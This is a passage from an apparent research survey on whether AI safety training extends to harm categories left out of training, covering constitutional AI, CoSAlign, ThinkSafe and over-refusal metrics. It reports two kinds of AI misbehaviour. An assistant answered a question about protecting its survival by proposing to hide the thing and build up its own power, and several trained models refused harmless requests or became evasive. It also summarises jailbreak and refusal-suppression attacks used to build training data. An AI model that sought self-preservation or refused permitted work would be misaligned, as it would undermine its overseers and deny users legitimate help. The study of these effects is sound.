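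Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, ran that test. They chose five traits an AI system might express: desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on its own identity. They wrote four principles against each trait and generated nearly 20,000 questions for each. Then they replaced the 20 principles with nine phrasings of a single idea, doing what is best for humanity. This gave them three preference models, each with 175 billion parameters.

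| Preference model | Principles | Training questions |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 20, against five traits | About the five traits |
| General, narrow questions | Nine versions of "best for humanity" | The same questions and answers |
| General, wide questions | Nine versions of "best for humanity" | 97,706 about many more traits |

None of the three models was trained on red-team prompts, but Kundu and colleagues tested them on ordinary harm using 500 pairs of answers. Four crowdworkers had agreed on which answer in each pair was less harmful. Both general models beat the specific one, and the model with wide questions did best. It also beat a preference model of the same size trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

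When the questions were the same, a general principle extended safety further beyond the harms covered in training than specific principles did. Using a wider range of questions with the same principle extended it further still, as expected from the reply about prompts. However, the wider set still contained some ordinary harm, including the generated question "Please tell everything you know that could threaten humanity."

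Specific principles did better on the traits they named. The advantage was small for most traits, but on self-identity the general models chose the safer answer only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. The general principle worked on the traits only at 175 billion parameters, although smaller preference models learned ordinary harmlessness fairly well. In the earlier work, adding principles had not improved harmlessness scores, so a longer constitution may be more useful for controlling particular behaviours than for reducing harm overall.

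The results for finished assistants are weaker evidence about unseen harms. Kundu and colleagues trained three assistants on the same mixture of prompts, a quarter of which were red-team prompts, nearly 200,000 in all. Crowdworkers judged the assistant trained with the general principle and human helpfulness data almost as harmless as one trained with ordinary constitutional AI. The general-principle assistant's preference model had generalised to red-team prompts, but the assistant itself was trained on them. The experiment therefore shows that a general principle can produce useful rewards for new harms, but not that an assistant will refuse harms missing from its own training prompts.

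Training the assistant on questions about the traits was not enough either. These questions made up another quarter of the ordinary constitutional assistant's training mixture, but its preference model had learned about harm from red-team prompts and the usual principles. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, this assistant still suggested hiding it and building up its own power. The assistant trained with the general principle and helpfulness data answered that it would not use deception or harm to ensure its survival. Training can therefore miss a harm in the comparisons used for the preference model as well as in the prompts used for the assistant.

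The third assistant's preference model was trained without helpfulness data, and its results show how refusal can be mistaken for safety. After about 250 training steps, the assistant grew evasive, and many of its replies began "I am not designed to". It was the safest of the three by an automatic harmfulness score, but crowdworkers, who were told to penalise evasion, rated it less harmless as training went on.

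Kundu and colleagues warn that a model trained on a general principle may look robustly harmless and still fail in unpredictable ways. The model has to decide what the principle means by "good for humanity", and its interpretation will depend on the cultures and languages in its pretraining data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares the problem to legal interpretation, adds that such a bias may be hard to detect before deployment. The model could easily misjudge harms that the training data rarely describes as harms.

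### Replications on small open models

Few developers can train a model with 52 or 175 billion parameters, so researchers have tried the method on much smaller ones. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) ran both stages on Llama 3-8B. The model first learned to follow instructions, then criticised and revised its own answers to red-team prompts from Anthropic's public dataset to produce 10,000 training examples. For the second stage, GPT-4o applied Anthropic's principles to choose between the model's answers in 5,000 pairs, and Zhang trained the model on these choices with DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

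| | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (HEx-PHI) | 71% | 42% | −41% |
| Conversation score out of 10 (MT-Bench) | 6.05 | 5.46 | −10% |
| First turn | 6.84 | 6.63 | −3% |
| Second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 | −19% |

The reported 40% improvement in harmlessness is relative, and the model still complied with 42% of the harmful requests. Most of the loss in helpfulness came in the second turn of conversation. Zhang doesn't break the attack results down by harm category, so they don't show whether harmlessness improved more for some harms than for others. Zhang also doesn't measure needless refusal.

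One of the training examples suggests why needless refusal would have been worth measuring. A user asks which bank robbers in history were the most effective. The model's first answer declines, saying the question would take an immense amount of research, and its second discusses the seriousness of bank robbery. GPT-4o preferred the first, so the pair trained the model to give a poor excuse rather than engage with a largely historical question.

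Zhang also found signs of model collapse, in which training on generated text degrades a model. The finished model sometimes kept repeating polite closing sentences, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the revised answers. Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but the evidence for this is thin. The experiment included only one size of model, and cleaning the data might have removed the emojis.

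Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested only the critique and revision steps, without fine-tuning. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and a version of Llama trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They first suppressed each model's refusals by removing a single direction from its internal activity. The models then answered 90 HarmBench prompts, criticised their answers and rewrote them.

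Both Llama models produced much less harm after revision, and the DeepSeek version eliminated it in several categories. Gemma and Qwen often failed to identify harmful answers, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful content. Ordinary Llama tended to identify the problem but add a warning instead of removing the content. All four models still did fairly well on multiple-choice safety questions, so identifying harm in a list of options did not guarantee identifying it in their own writing.

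This study reports results for each of its six harm categories, but with 15 prompts per category, a harm rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Because the study involved no training, it also can't show how a model handles harms that its training left out. The results do show that a small model may be a poor source of feedback, since a principle can't improve a label if the model applying it fails to detect the harm.

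### Giving the model the policy when it answers

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoSAlign, a method that trains a model to follow whatever written safety policy is in its prompt. Constitutional AI also uses written principles, but its assistant answers without them in the prompt. With CoSAlign, a game studio could allow violent dialogue while a school forbids it.

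The training data has to make the model use the policy, so Zhang and colleagues paired each prompt with several policies, some of which allowed the request and some of which did not. They took about 40,000 prompts from two safety datasets and grouped the risks in them into eight categories. They then generated policies that allowed different combinations of these categories. There are $2^8 = 256$ combinations, and writing each one with ten templates gave 2,560 policies.

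Zhang and colleagues generated answers with GPT-4o and a version of it with its safety training removed. A judge model then listed the risks in each answer, and a scoring rule gave a small penalty for an allowed risk, a medium one for failing to address the request and a large one for a forbidden risk. Suppose these penalties are 0.1, 1 and 3. Under a policy that permits violence, a violent fight scene gets a penalty of 0.1 and a refusal gets 1, so the scene is preferred. Under a policy that forbids violence, the scene gets 3, so the refusal is preferred. Since the right answer changes with the policy, the model cannot do well by refusing based on the topic alone. The full set had 122,000 preference pairs, which the researchers used for supervised fine-tuning and then DPO.

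They measured the result with the CoSA-Score:

$$\text{CoSA-Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\, s_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the helpfulness of an answer, from 0 to 1, and $s_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with the policy and −1 if it doesn't. A refusal has a helpfulness of 0, so a model that refuses everything scores 0.

To test how models handle new policies, Zhang and colleagues left weapons, drugs and sexual content out of training. The test had 3,200 prompts and eight policies, three of which drew on the excluded categories. The results below, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, are the share of answers that were helpful and followed the policy and the share that were helpful but broke it.

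| Method | Seen policies: score | Helpful, safe | Helpful, unsafe | Unseen policies: score | Helpful, safe | Helpful, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Policy and five examples | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| CoSAlign, supervised stage only | 0.238 | 47.5% | 17.2% | 0.189 | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| CoSAlign, both stages | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

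CoSAlign raised the score by 0.226 on seen policies and 0.202 on unseen ones, compared with putting the policy in the prompt, so most of the gain carried over. But the gain came from answering more of the requests that the policies allowed. Helpful answers that broke an unseen policy also rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. This is good evidence that a model can learn to apply new permissions, but weaker evidence that it learns to follow new prohibitions.

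When a policy forbade one of the held-out categories, the trained model produced that content less often than other forbidden content. This may reflect the starting model's general safety training rather than successful transfer, since that training very likely covered weapons and drugs, and CoSAlign never taught the model to write about them when allowed. The highest rate of forbidden content was in "Other Harms", a residual category of rare and dissimilar risks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their method struggles with such risks.

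A smaller benchmark called CoSApien tests policies that go beyond combinations of categories. Professional red-teamers wrote its five policies, each with 40 prompts. A game studio's policy allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs, and a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions forbids alcoholic drinks. When asked for a story about a character who opens a bar, the CoSAlign model wrote about one who serves juice, coffee and tea. Human judges found that 8.0% of its answers were helpful but broke the policy, compared with 23.5% for a supervised Llama model with five examples in its prompt. Both models made the most mistakes on requests that the policy only partly allowed, though only 21 of the 200 prompts were of this kind.

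### Later work on written policies

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reused the CoSApien policies and again found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused more than the policies required. Llama Guard, a model built to filter harmful content, barely changed its judgements when the policy changed. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) kept the CoSA-Score but had three judge models vote on safety to reduce the influence of any one judge's bias.

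*PolicyAlign* (2026) returned to training a written policy into the model. On Llama 3.2 3B, it cut the average harm rate across four benchmarks from 19.3% to 4.7%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 5.6%. The two methods differed more on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The original model scored 92.0, and the score fell to 90.0 with PolicyAlign, 73.2 with supervised fine-tuning, and 68.8 with the policy in the prompt and no training.

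## Tests on harm categories left out of training

A held-out category is a fair test of whether safety extends to new harms only if the model has not already learned to refuse it. CoSAlign's developers started with a Llama model that had probably learned to refuse much of what they held out. Del Pinal and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with a model that complied with almost every request.

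### Training one model broadly and narrowly

The researchers fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, producing a helpful-only model that gave harmful answers to 92.1% of test requests. They then trained it with the supervised stage of constitutional AI, using critiques and revisions written by Hermes 3, a model with 405 billion parameters. They wanted a model with little safety training for this step because a strong tendency to refuse might have overridden the constitution.

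Each of the four constitutions has ten articles. The consequentialist constitution requires the assistant to judge actions by their results, while the deontological one sets duties and prohibitions that hold regardless of them. The virtuous constitution calls for honesty, justice and independent judgement. The subordinate constitution, based on Aristotle's account of the natural slave, requires the assistant to pursue goals that humans set and never to choose its own.

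In one training prompt, a user asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation. The helpful-only model listed more than 35 ways, including gossip and false accusations. After three rounds of revision, all four constitutions led to a refusal, but for different reasons. The consequentialist answer warned of pain for colleagues and damage to the team, while the deontological answer appealed to the co-worker's dignity and rights.

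Each model trained on 1,000 examples, half ordinary helpful answers and half safety examples. In broad training, the safety examples covered weapons, cybercrime, harassment, misinformation and other harms. In narrow training, all 500 came from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Broad and narrow models therefore trained on the same amount of safety data, which differed only in how many harms it covered. There were four broad models, one for each of four constitutions, and eight narrow models, two for each constitution.

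Two judge models, Claude and Gemini, screened the narrow training sets. They found chemical or biological content in 2 of 700 harassment prompts, and the researchers removed both. The judges found no misinformation in 700 prompts about illegal acts. Chemical and biological requests were therefore a held-out category for the harassment models, as misinformation was for the models trained on illegal acts. Del Pinal and colleagues chose these combinations because the topics are far apart.

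For the main test, each model answered 240 HarmBench requests five times, and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled every answer harmful or safe.

### How much safety reached the held-out categories

Under every constitution, narrow training cut the harm rate on the held-out category by more than half. Broad training nearly always cut it much further. The recovered share puts the two side by side. It is the drop in harm rate from narrow training divided by the drop from broad training, measured on the same held-out category:

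$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{h_0 - h_{\text{narrow}}}{h_0 - h_{\text{broad}}}$$

Here $h_0$ is the harm rate of the helpful-only model. A share of 0 means narrow training did not change the harm rate in the held-out category, and a share of 1 means it lowered the rate as much as broad training did. Del Pinal and colleagues do not report this share, but the harm rates they report are enough to calculate it.

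With the deontological constitution, harassment training cut the harm rate on chemical and biological requests from 97.6% to 36.7%, a drop of 60.9 points. Broad training cut it to 7.6%, a drop of 90.0 points. Harassment training therefore recovered 0.68 (60.9 / 90.0) of the reduction from broad training.

| Narrow training and held-out category | Constitution | Before | Broad | Narrow | Recovered share |
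|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, tested on chemical and biological | Virtuous | 97.6% | 8.6% | 44.3% | 0.60 |
| | Subordinate | 97.6% | 10.5% | 44.3% | 0.61 |
| | Deontological | 97.6% | 7.6% | 36.7% | 0.68 |
| | Consequentialist | 97.6% | 13.8% | 31.9% | 0.78 |
| Illegal acts, tested on misinformation | Consequentialist | 90.7% | 5.2% | 24.4% | 0.78 |
| | Deontological | 90.7% | 3.0% | 15.2% | 0.86 |
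| | Virtuous | 90.7% | 4.1% | 13.3% | 0.89 |
| | Subordinate | 90.7% | 24.1% | 28.9% | 0.93 |

A model can have a high recovered share and still be unsafe. The subordinate model trained on illegal acts has the highest share in the table, 0.93, but it gave harmful answers to 28.9% of misinformation requests, the worst result of the four. Its share is high because broad training worked badly under the same constitution. The virtuous model has a slightly lower share but less than half the harm rate.

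Even the virtuous model's harm rate of 13.3% is more than three times the rate after broad training. On chemical and biological requests, where one competent answer could do serious damage, the harassment models gave harmful answers 32% to 44% of the time. Safety clearly spread to a topic the narrow training did not cover, but the models still gave harmful answers at a rate few developers would accept.

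Drops of more than 50 points are too large to be chance, but the differences between constitutions are less certain. HarmBench supplied only 42 chemical and biological requests, and the study's significance tests treat five answers to the same request as independent observations. If a model tends to answer a given request the same way each time, a harm rate of 40% has a standard error of up to 7.6 points, so the gap between 31.9% and 36.7% could easily be noise. The study also trained only one model for each combination of constitution and training set, so a second training run might change the order of the constitutions.

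Subject to that caution, the ranking of constitutions changed with the training data. The virtuous model was the safest after broad training, with an overall harm rate of 4.4%, but the consequentialist model was the safest after harassment training, at 18.5%. Three constitutions had almost the same harm rate on misinformation after broad training, but after training on illegal acts the consequentialist model's rate was about 10 percentage points higher than those of the other two. Del Pinal and colleagues argue that developers should therefore compare constitutions on harms outside the training data as well as inside it.

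### Why closeness between categories matters

The figures below are harm rates for every other category in the same experiment, averaged over the four constitutions. Only the two held-out combinations in the previous table were screened for overlap.

| Test category | Before | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and bullying | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| General harms, such as violence and discrimination | 96% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
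| Illegal activities | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 10% | 39% | 9% |

The harassment models did best on harassment and general harms, and worst on cybercrime and on chemical and biological requests. That order roughly follows how much each kind of request resembles harassment. Insults and threats of violence both target a person, while a question about malware or a toxin may not mention a victim.

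The models trained on illegal acts matched the broadly trained models on chemical and biological requests, and did slightly better under three of the four constitutions. The recovered share would be between 0.96 and 1.06. But on misinformation, the models trained on illegal acts had about twice the harm rate of the broadly trained models.

Similarity between the harms could explain this. A request for a toxin resembles other requests for practical help with a crime, so a model trained to refuse those may also refuse the toxin request, while a request for false stories about an election looks quite different. Overlap between the training and test prompts could also explain it. The judges screened the prompts about illegal acts only for misinformation, so some may have concerned drugs or weapons. One chemical and biological test prompt that Del Pinal and colleagues print is about where to buy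 party drugs, which fits the category of illegal acts just as well. If the training set contained similar prompts, the harm was not new to the model.

A filter that works in both directions would help to separate the two explanations. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes one, though it removes parts of a model's network instead of training the model to refuse. The filter excludes every prompt in the test category from the data used to change the model, and every prompt in that data's category from the test.

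Safety training plausibly carries over better to harms that resemble the ones it covered. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) found that models have signals for particular kinds of harm as well as a general one, and that the particular signals can also trigger refusal. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained models to stop refusing in one domain, which also lowered refusals in unrelated domains by amounts that depended on the domain they chose.

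Removing knowledge seems to have a more local effect. *SoSBench* (2025) reports that models trained to forget hazardous biology and chemistry became safer mostly because they performed worse in biology, and that these gains did not extend to other sciences.

Narrow training did not outperform broad training even on the category it covered. Models trained on 500 safety examples about illegal acts gave harmful answers to 10% of requests about illegal activities, compared with 7% after broad training, which included fewer examples on that topic. Variety may therefore help with familiar harms as well as new ones. However, HarmBench may define the category differently from the training data, which would also put the narrow models at a disadvantage.

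### The missing copyright results

HarmBench also includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Del Pinal and colleagues excluded these requests because even the broadly trained models did badly on them. They suspect their training prompts included few good examples about copyright, but say the constitutions may also have handled the topic poorly.

If the suspicion is right, broad training left out copyright by accident and did not generalise to it, possibly because a request for a chapter of a novel has none of the hostile or dangerous wording found in other harmful requests. The evidence is incomplete, because the study gives no harm rates for the copyright items and larger models with full safety training failed on them too. But leaving them out removes what may be the hardest case for generalisation, so the reported averages probably make both broad and narrow training look better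 than they are.

### What else the narrow models learned

Narrow training might have taught the models only to decline unpleasant requests. To check, Del Pinal and colleagues showed each model 360 statements about ethics, such as that it should maximise the happiness of as many people as possible, and asked whether it would say them. None of the training data resembled these questions. The table shows how often models agreed with the statements in two of the four groups.

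| Model | Agreed with deontology | Agreed with utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 63% | 61% |
| Deontological, broad | 63% | 16% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 96% | 35% |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 94% | 60% |
| Consequentialist, broad | 13% | 82% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 32% | 84% |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 56% | 75% |

Training on examples about harassment alone shifted a model's stated views on ethics in general toward its constitution. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that narrow training brings out a specific ethical persona (a character the model learned to imitate in pretraining), not just a generic good assistant.

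The results for the other two constitutions are less clear. The helpful-only model already agreed with 93% of statements about virtue, so training on the virtuous constitution could not raise agreement much. The broad subordinate model's agreement with statements about deferring to authority fell from 57% before training to 33% after, but it mostly hedged and rarely disagreed.

A simpler explanation is that the models learned a vocabulary. The deontological training answers refer to moral norms and inviolable dignity, and a model that has learned to write this way will probably endorse statements that use the same terms. The test shows that reasons given in answers about harassment can influence answers on other subjects, but not that those reasons made the models refuse chemical and biological requests.

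### Whether the models just refused more

Del Pinal and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Every HarmBench request in their test is harmful, and the judge labeled flat refusals, warnings and useful answers without dangerous detail all as "safe". A model that had learned to refuse anything that sounded unpleasant could have produced the same harm rates.

Two features of the study count against the most extreme version of this explanation. Half of the training examples were ordinary helpful answers, which should have discouraged blanket refusal, and the narrow models gave definite opinions on most of the statements about ethics. But those statements do not resemble harmful requests, so the opinions are weak evidence of how a model would treat a chemistry student's question about toxic gases. The broad subordinate model agreed with at most 42% of the statements in any group and disagreed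 with at most 5%. Training had therefore made it evasive about harmless questions, which gives some reason for concern.

The study also covers only one small model and two screened combinations of training and test category, out of 30 possible with HarmBench's six remaining categories. A far larger model wrote the training answers, so the results do not show that a small model could do as well if trained on its own answers.

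Some older evidence suggests that safety gains can carry over from one type of harm to another without a constitution. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples*, began with fewer than 100 example questions and answers. A model wrote new questions, answered each by imitating the most similar examples it had, trained on the results and repeated the cycle. Guo and colleagues report that the safety gains carried over between harm domains in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers for testing safety. Their method gives the model no written principles, so the gains that carried over must have come from the examples.

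### Unseen topics in models with earlier safety training

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) studied models that already refuse many harmful requests, which are the kind most developers work with. They built Egida, a collection of 2,949 dangerous requests that they also rewrote with 18 styles of jailbreak, for a total of 61,830 prompts. They trained the models on six topics, including violent crime, cybercrime and hate, and tested them on three others: illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crime, and health. The test also used jailbreak styles that did not appear in training.

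The experiments used DPO to train four instruction-following models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Qwen 2.5. Each preference pair combined an unsafe answer from the model being trained with a safe one from Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small. *More is Less* had found that models gained little safety when another model's answer was automatically preferred to their own, but here the two answers in every pair differed in safety.

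Attack success fell by 10% to 30% on the unseen topics and jailbreaks. Three of the four models made most of their gains within the first 2,000 pairs. Attack success rates varied much more between jailbreak styles than between topics.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then trained models on one, two, four or six topics. The number of topics made little difference, while the number of pairs mattered more. This seems to conflict with the Mistral experiment, where training on one category left far more harm than broad training did, but the starting models likely explain the difference. Llama and Qwen had already gone through alignment that probably covered all of Egida's topics, so extra pairs on any one topic could strengthen refusals they had already learned. The helpful-only Mistral model had learned almost no refusals beforehand.

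Egida's training and test topics also overlap. The training topic of violent crime includes bioterrorism, and the test topic of illegal weapons includes bioweapons. A request to culture a pathogen for an attack could reasonably go under either. The results are good evidence that a small amount of further training helps on related topics, but weaker evidence about harms that a model has never learned to refuse.

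Unlike Del Pinal and colleagues, this team measured over-refusal, using OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable in three models, but in Llama 3.1 70B the rate rose above 20% after training on close to 4,000 pairs. That model was also the safest of the four, so some of its apparent safety probably came from refusing more often. When the researchers extended training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 50,000 examples, it refused up to 70% of the hardest harmless prompts. Qwen 2.5 72B's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples.

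The order of the training data may matter as well as the amount. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, build on earlier evidence that DPO safety training generalises poorly to unfamiliar data. They sorted preference pairs by difficulty and, during training, updated the copy of the model that DPO normally keeps frozen. With 75% of the data, this method matched the safety of ordinary training.

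### Testing on outside benchmarks

Researchers more often train on prompts from one source and test on benchmarks from another. Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) did this in *From Threat to Tool* with a method they call refusal-aware injection. The method uses a model's own refusal of a harmful request as the chosen answer. It produces the rejected answer with an attack that steers the model away from refusal as it generates text. A safety classifier then checks that the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is not.

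They generated pairs for 2,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's public dataset, and made other sets of pairs with three existing attacks. They then trained a version of Alpaca on each set with a variant of DPO that averages log-probability over the answer's length. The averaging matters for safety data because refusals tend to be much shorter than harmful answers. The table shows harm rates on new prompts from the training source and on three outside benchmarks.

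| Source of rejected answers | Training source | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.1% | 52.0% | 34.4% | 54.0% |
| Jailbreak templates | 5.1% | 46.0% | 31.3% | 43.1% |
| Refusal suppressed inside the model | 0.5% | 23.0% | 13.8% | 11.7% |
| Aligned and unaligned models combined | 0.5% | 19.0% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Refusal-aware injection | 0.5% | 15.0% | 7.2% | 7.9% |

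Three of the trained models each gave a harmful answer to only one of the 217 prompts from the training source. On JailbreakBench, their harm rates ranged from 15% to 23%. Testing only on prompts from the training source would have made all three look equally safe and nearly perfect.

The rejected answers affected how well safety extended to harms left out of training, since the training prompts were otherwise alike. Chae and colleagues credit the quality of their harmful answers, which were more fluent and more consistently harmful than those from other attacks. Training on poor pairs could even make a model more harmful. When they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on pairs made by combining aligned and unaligned models, its average harm rate on the three outside benchmarks rose from about 42% to 49%.

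These benchmarks come from new sources but may not contain new harms. Chae and colleagues held out no category, and crowdworkers' attempts to provoke a model very probably include the fraud, violence and drug requests that make up most benchmarks. Scores on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than 0.2 points, so the models kept their abilities. These tests do not measure whether the models still answer harmless requests that look harmful, because a multiple-choice science question gives a model no reason to refuse.

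### Weak categories behind a good average

All these studies report averages, which depend on the mix of requests in the benchmark. The virtuous model trained on harassment had an overall harm rate of 22.0%, but its rate was 1.0% on harassment and 44.3% on chemical and biological requests. Its overall rate would have been lower if the test had included more harassment requests and fewer chemical and biological ones.

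Safety can lag in some harm categories even when training covers them. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, argue that most preference training reduces safety to a single measure and applies it equally to every pair. The resulting models look safe on average but stay relatively unsafe in a minority of categories.

Cat-DPO gives each harm category its own safety margin. The margin tightens while the model still produces unsafe answers in that category and relaxes once the model improves. Yang and colleagues tested the method on two models and compared it with six other forms of preference training. It improved both helpfulness and harmlessness overall and narrowed the gap between the best and worst categories. But the margins can respond only to categories labeled in the training data, so the method has no direct way to correct a weakness on any other harm.

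## Self-generated refusals and the rise in needless refusal

A model that complies with a harmful request may still be able to recognise that the request is harmful. Developers can use this ability by telling the model to refuse, recording its refusals and training it on them. This requires no constitution or stronger model, and the refusals are in the model's own style. But training on many refusals can also teach the model to refuse more often in general.

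### How ThinkSafe makes its training data

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, used this approach on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Training in mathematics and code can erode a model's refusals, but Lee and colleagues suspected that its knowledge of what is harmful survives. Their method has four steps:

1. Put an instruction before each harmful prompt, saying that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse.
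2. Record the model's reasoning and answer. Harmless prompts get no instruction.
3. Have Llama Guard 3, a judge model, discard the answers it considers unsafe.
4. Fine-tune the model on the remaining answers without the instruction, so that it learns to refuse unprompted.

Without the instruction, the filter mostly keeps prompts that the model already handles safely. Lee and colleagues tried a version that sampled five answers to each prompt without the instruction and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $\alpha$, the filter keeps it with probability $\alpha^5$, which is 59% for $\alpha = 0.9$ and 3% for $\alpha = 0.5$. Training Qwen3-8B on the prompts it kept gave no improvement.

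Their case for using the model's own answers rests on a short identity. Let $p$ be the model's distribution of answers to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share that passes the filter, and $p^+$ the distribution that remains after the filter removes the rest. For any distribution $r$ of acceptable answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $r$ is from the model's existing behaviour. The first term on the right is the same for every $r$, and the second is zero only when $r = p^+$, so the model's own accepted answers require the smallest change. Answers from another model add to the divergence. The instruction to refuse can also add to it, because it changes which refusals the model writes.

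The table compares ThinkSafe with two other methods on Qwen3-8B. STAR-1 trains on 1,000 examples with reasoning from a larger model. DirectRefusal attaches the same line of reasoning to 1,000 existing refusals. The first three result columns are harm rates, and the last is the share of safe prompts refused on XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals |
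|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 4.5% | 38.4% | 0.4% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.1% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| STAR-1 | 24.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 6.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 24.4% | 1.9% | 28.1% | 37.6% |

ThinkSafe cut harm rates sharply, while refusals of safe prompts rose only from one to three out of 250. The same judge filtered the training data and scored the harm rates, which could have made the method look more effective than it was, but filtering with a different judge gave nearly the same results.

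The evidence on unseen harms is weaker because Lee and colleagues held out no harm category, and their training prompts come from a dataset built on WildJailbreak, which is also one of the benchmarks. The method also relies on knowledge already in the model, and Lee and colleagues caution that a base model without earlier safety training may lack it. The smallest model they tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, still gave harmful answers to 40% of HarmBench requests after training.

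### Two models with the same harm rate

The STAR-1 and DirectRefusal models had the same harm rate on HarmBench and nearly the same average across the three benchmarks, but the DirectRefusal model refused 94 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, while the STAR-1 model refused 17. XSTest also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench is a larger, automatically generated benchmark, and FalseReject provides training data meant to reduce over-refusal.

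Signal detection theory offers a way to separate good judgement from readiness to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treat a refused harmful request as a hit and a refused harmless one as a false alarm. With $H$ as the hit rate and $F$ as the false alarm rate,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

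The function $z$ converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.95) \approx 1.64$. A higher $d'$ means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better. A lower $c$ means it refuses both kinds of request more readily.

Take two invented models and assume that every answer to a harmful request does harm.

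| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 10 of 200 (5%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| $d'$ | 3.29 | 1.64 |
| $c$ | 0 | −0.82 |

A and B look equally safe if only harm rates are reported, but much of B's apparent safety comes from a readiness to refuse that extends to harmless requests. Suppose B's developer adjusts it to refuse only 5% of harmless requests, as A does. If its $d'$ stays at 1.64, its hit rate drops to 50%, and it answers half of the harmful requests.

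Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern when they gave 13 models different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Every model refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The effects on $d'$ were smaller and less consistent. They changed the models' instructions rather than their weights, but training on refusals could plausibly have the same effect.

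### Training on political persuasion alone

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) applied a recipe close to ThinkSafe's to a single kind of harm. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion, but keep answering factual questions on the same subjects. Because the training covered only one kind of harm, benchmarks on other harms show how far its effects spread.

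To produce the prompts, a generator divided politics into subtopics and then into specific points. It wrote requests about each point in the voices of 38 personas, from moderates to radicals, and removed near-duplicates. The model then answered each request under an instruction to refuse. WildGuard, a judge model that detects both refusals and harm, checked the answers, and only those it recognised as refusals entered the training set.

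With one attempt per prompt, the filter removed 8,009 of 40,293 prompts, or 19.88%. These may be the hardest prompts in the set, because the filter usually drops a prompt when the model answers it despite an explicit instruction to refuse. In an invented example, a pool has 8,000 easy prompts, which the model refuses 95% of the time when instructed, and 2,000 hard ones, which it refuses 20% of the time. The filter keeps 7,600 easy prompts and 400 hard ones. It removes only 20% of the pool, but the hard prompts, where the model most needs practice, fall from 20% of the pool to 5% of the training set.

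ThinkSafe's filter removed only 0.16% of harmful prompts for the same model. One likely reason is that the two filters apply different standards. Llama Guard accepts any answer it classifies as safe, and its elections category covers only false information about electoral systems. It could therefore accept persuasive campaign writing that López-Ávila and colleagues would discard. Qwen3-8B also refused only 9.47% of such requests before training.

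To recover the lost prompts, López-Ávila and colleagues tried again with the same instruction, then with a stronger one, which left 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal. Another repair needed less computation and gave each failed prompt a general refusal borrowed from another prompt. They do not claim that either repair produced a better final model than the others. Some losses may also have been WildGuard's mistakes, so it is plausible that the lost prompts were the "hardest", but this was not measured.

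### Why the broader safety was not judgement alone

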